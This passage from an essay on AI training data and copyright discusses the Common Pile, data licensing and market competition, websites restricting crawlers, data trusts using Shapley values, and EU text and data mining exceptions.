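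Developers can also train on material they can use without negotiating. In 2025 a group of researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). These performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power. A university can therefore build a useful model without buying licences or risking a lawsuit. But the early Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind today's best, so the result doesn't show that developers can now do without material they would have to pay to license.

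Supporters of training rights have a strong reply to the charge that these rights protect large developers. A few companies already dominated the market for general models before most training licences existed, so abolishing the licences would be unlikely to break up that market. If training needed no permission, Google and OpenAI would still have the computing power, the customers and the best-paid researchers, and they would keep the money they now pay to publishers.

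This seems right for general models but less convincing for specialised ones, where free access to data could allow several more companies to compete. It also leaves open who should receive the money that large developers would save. Reddit's licence moves money from Google to Reddit, and Reddit's users would hardly notice if the payments stopped, whereas the authors whom Microsoft paid $2,500 a book would lose income.

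### Websites that close to crawlers

Many developers never negotiated with anyone, because they could collect public web pages with crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy what they find. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The request is only a convention, so crawlers can ignore it unless the site also blocks them.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured how quickly websites were restricting crawling. Its paper *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply three large training datasets. In one of these, C4, robots.txt restrictions closed off at least 5 percent of all the text within a year, and at least 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text in C4.

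These figures are a snapshot from 2024, but they show a problem that licence prices do not reflect. The first sites to restrict crawling tend to have the freshest and most carefully edited text. Developers that copied those sites earlier may still have the old versions, while newcomers have to ask for permission. Restrictions aimed at commercial AI companies can also shut out academics and archives, because a site may block every unfamiliar crawler regardless of its purpose. A university that respects robots.txt then has less text to use than a company that ignores it.

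Property rights explain only some of these restrictions. A website can block crawlers without owning the copyright in its content, and Reddit relied on its terms of service and related claims when it sued Anthropic in 2025. Weak rights over training may encourage sites to restrict access. If anyone may train on any page they can access, a publisher can charge AI developers only by keeping them out, and a login page that stops crawlers also stops casual readers. A publisher with a reliable right to payment could leave its pages open and still charge developers.

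### Ways to keep the market open

Non-exclusive licences are the easiest improvement. An exclusive deal lets a large developer pay both to use data and to keep it from competitors. Competition authorities could forbid such deals for very large collections while still letting owners charge for licences. But a ban on exclusive deals would not have helped Ross, which could not get a licence of any kind.

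*Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement during training, proposes data trusts that would license many creators' works on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If owners had to take part, a company such as Ross could insist on a licence. A voluntary trust would probably not include Thomson Reuters' headnotes, for the reasons Jones and Tonetti give. The paper suggests a single standardised fee. This would be simple to administer, but it could recreate the problem of the $60 million licence unless it were a percentage of revenue.

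The same paper suggests that trusts could divide the money using Data Shapley values, which measure how much each work adds to a model, averaged over different sets of other works. Suppose a developer gains $100 from having either of two nearly identical recipe sites and nothing more from having both. In separate negotiations, each site would get almost nothing, because it adds nothing if the developer already has the other. The Shapley method averages what each site adds across both possible orders. Each adds $100 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each receives $50. The method handles replaceable data well, but a trust would have to rely on estimates for a large model, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra work and makes the exact values very hard to calculate.

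Public datasets would help developers that can't afford any licence. Governments could pay to digitise works that are out of copyright, and could buy broad permission to use some newer ones. Taxpayers would bear the cost instead of start-ups. Because large developers could use the datasets too, the datasets would do little to reduce their lead, but universities could study and build models more easily.

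EU law lets universities and other research organisations copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, and copyright owners can't opt out or override this by contract. Commercial developers may also mine works, unless the owner has opted out. But companies can use datasets built for research to train commercial products. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled links to billions of captioned images, which the company Stability AI used to train its image generator. A Hamburg court held in 2024 that LAION could rely on the research exception when it copied a photographer's picture to build the dataset. Legislators could let researchers share such datasets freely with each other and still require companies to pay if they train commercial models on them.
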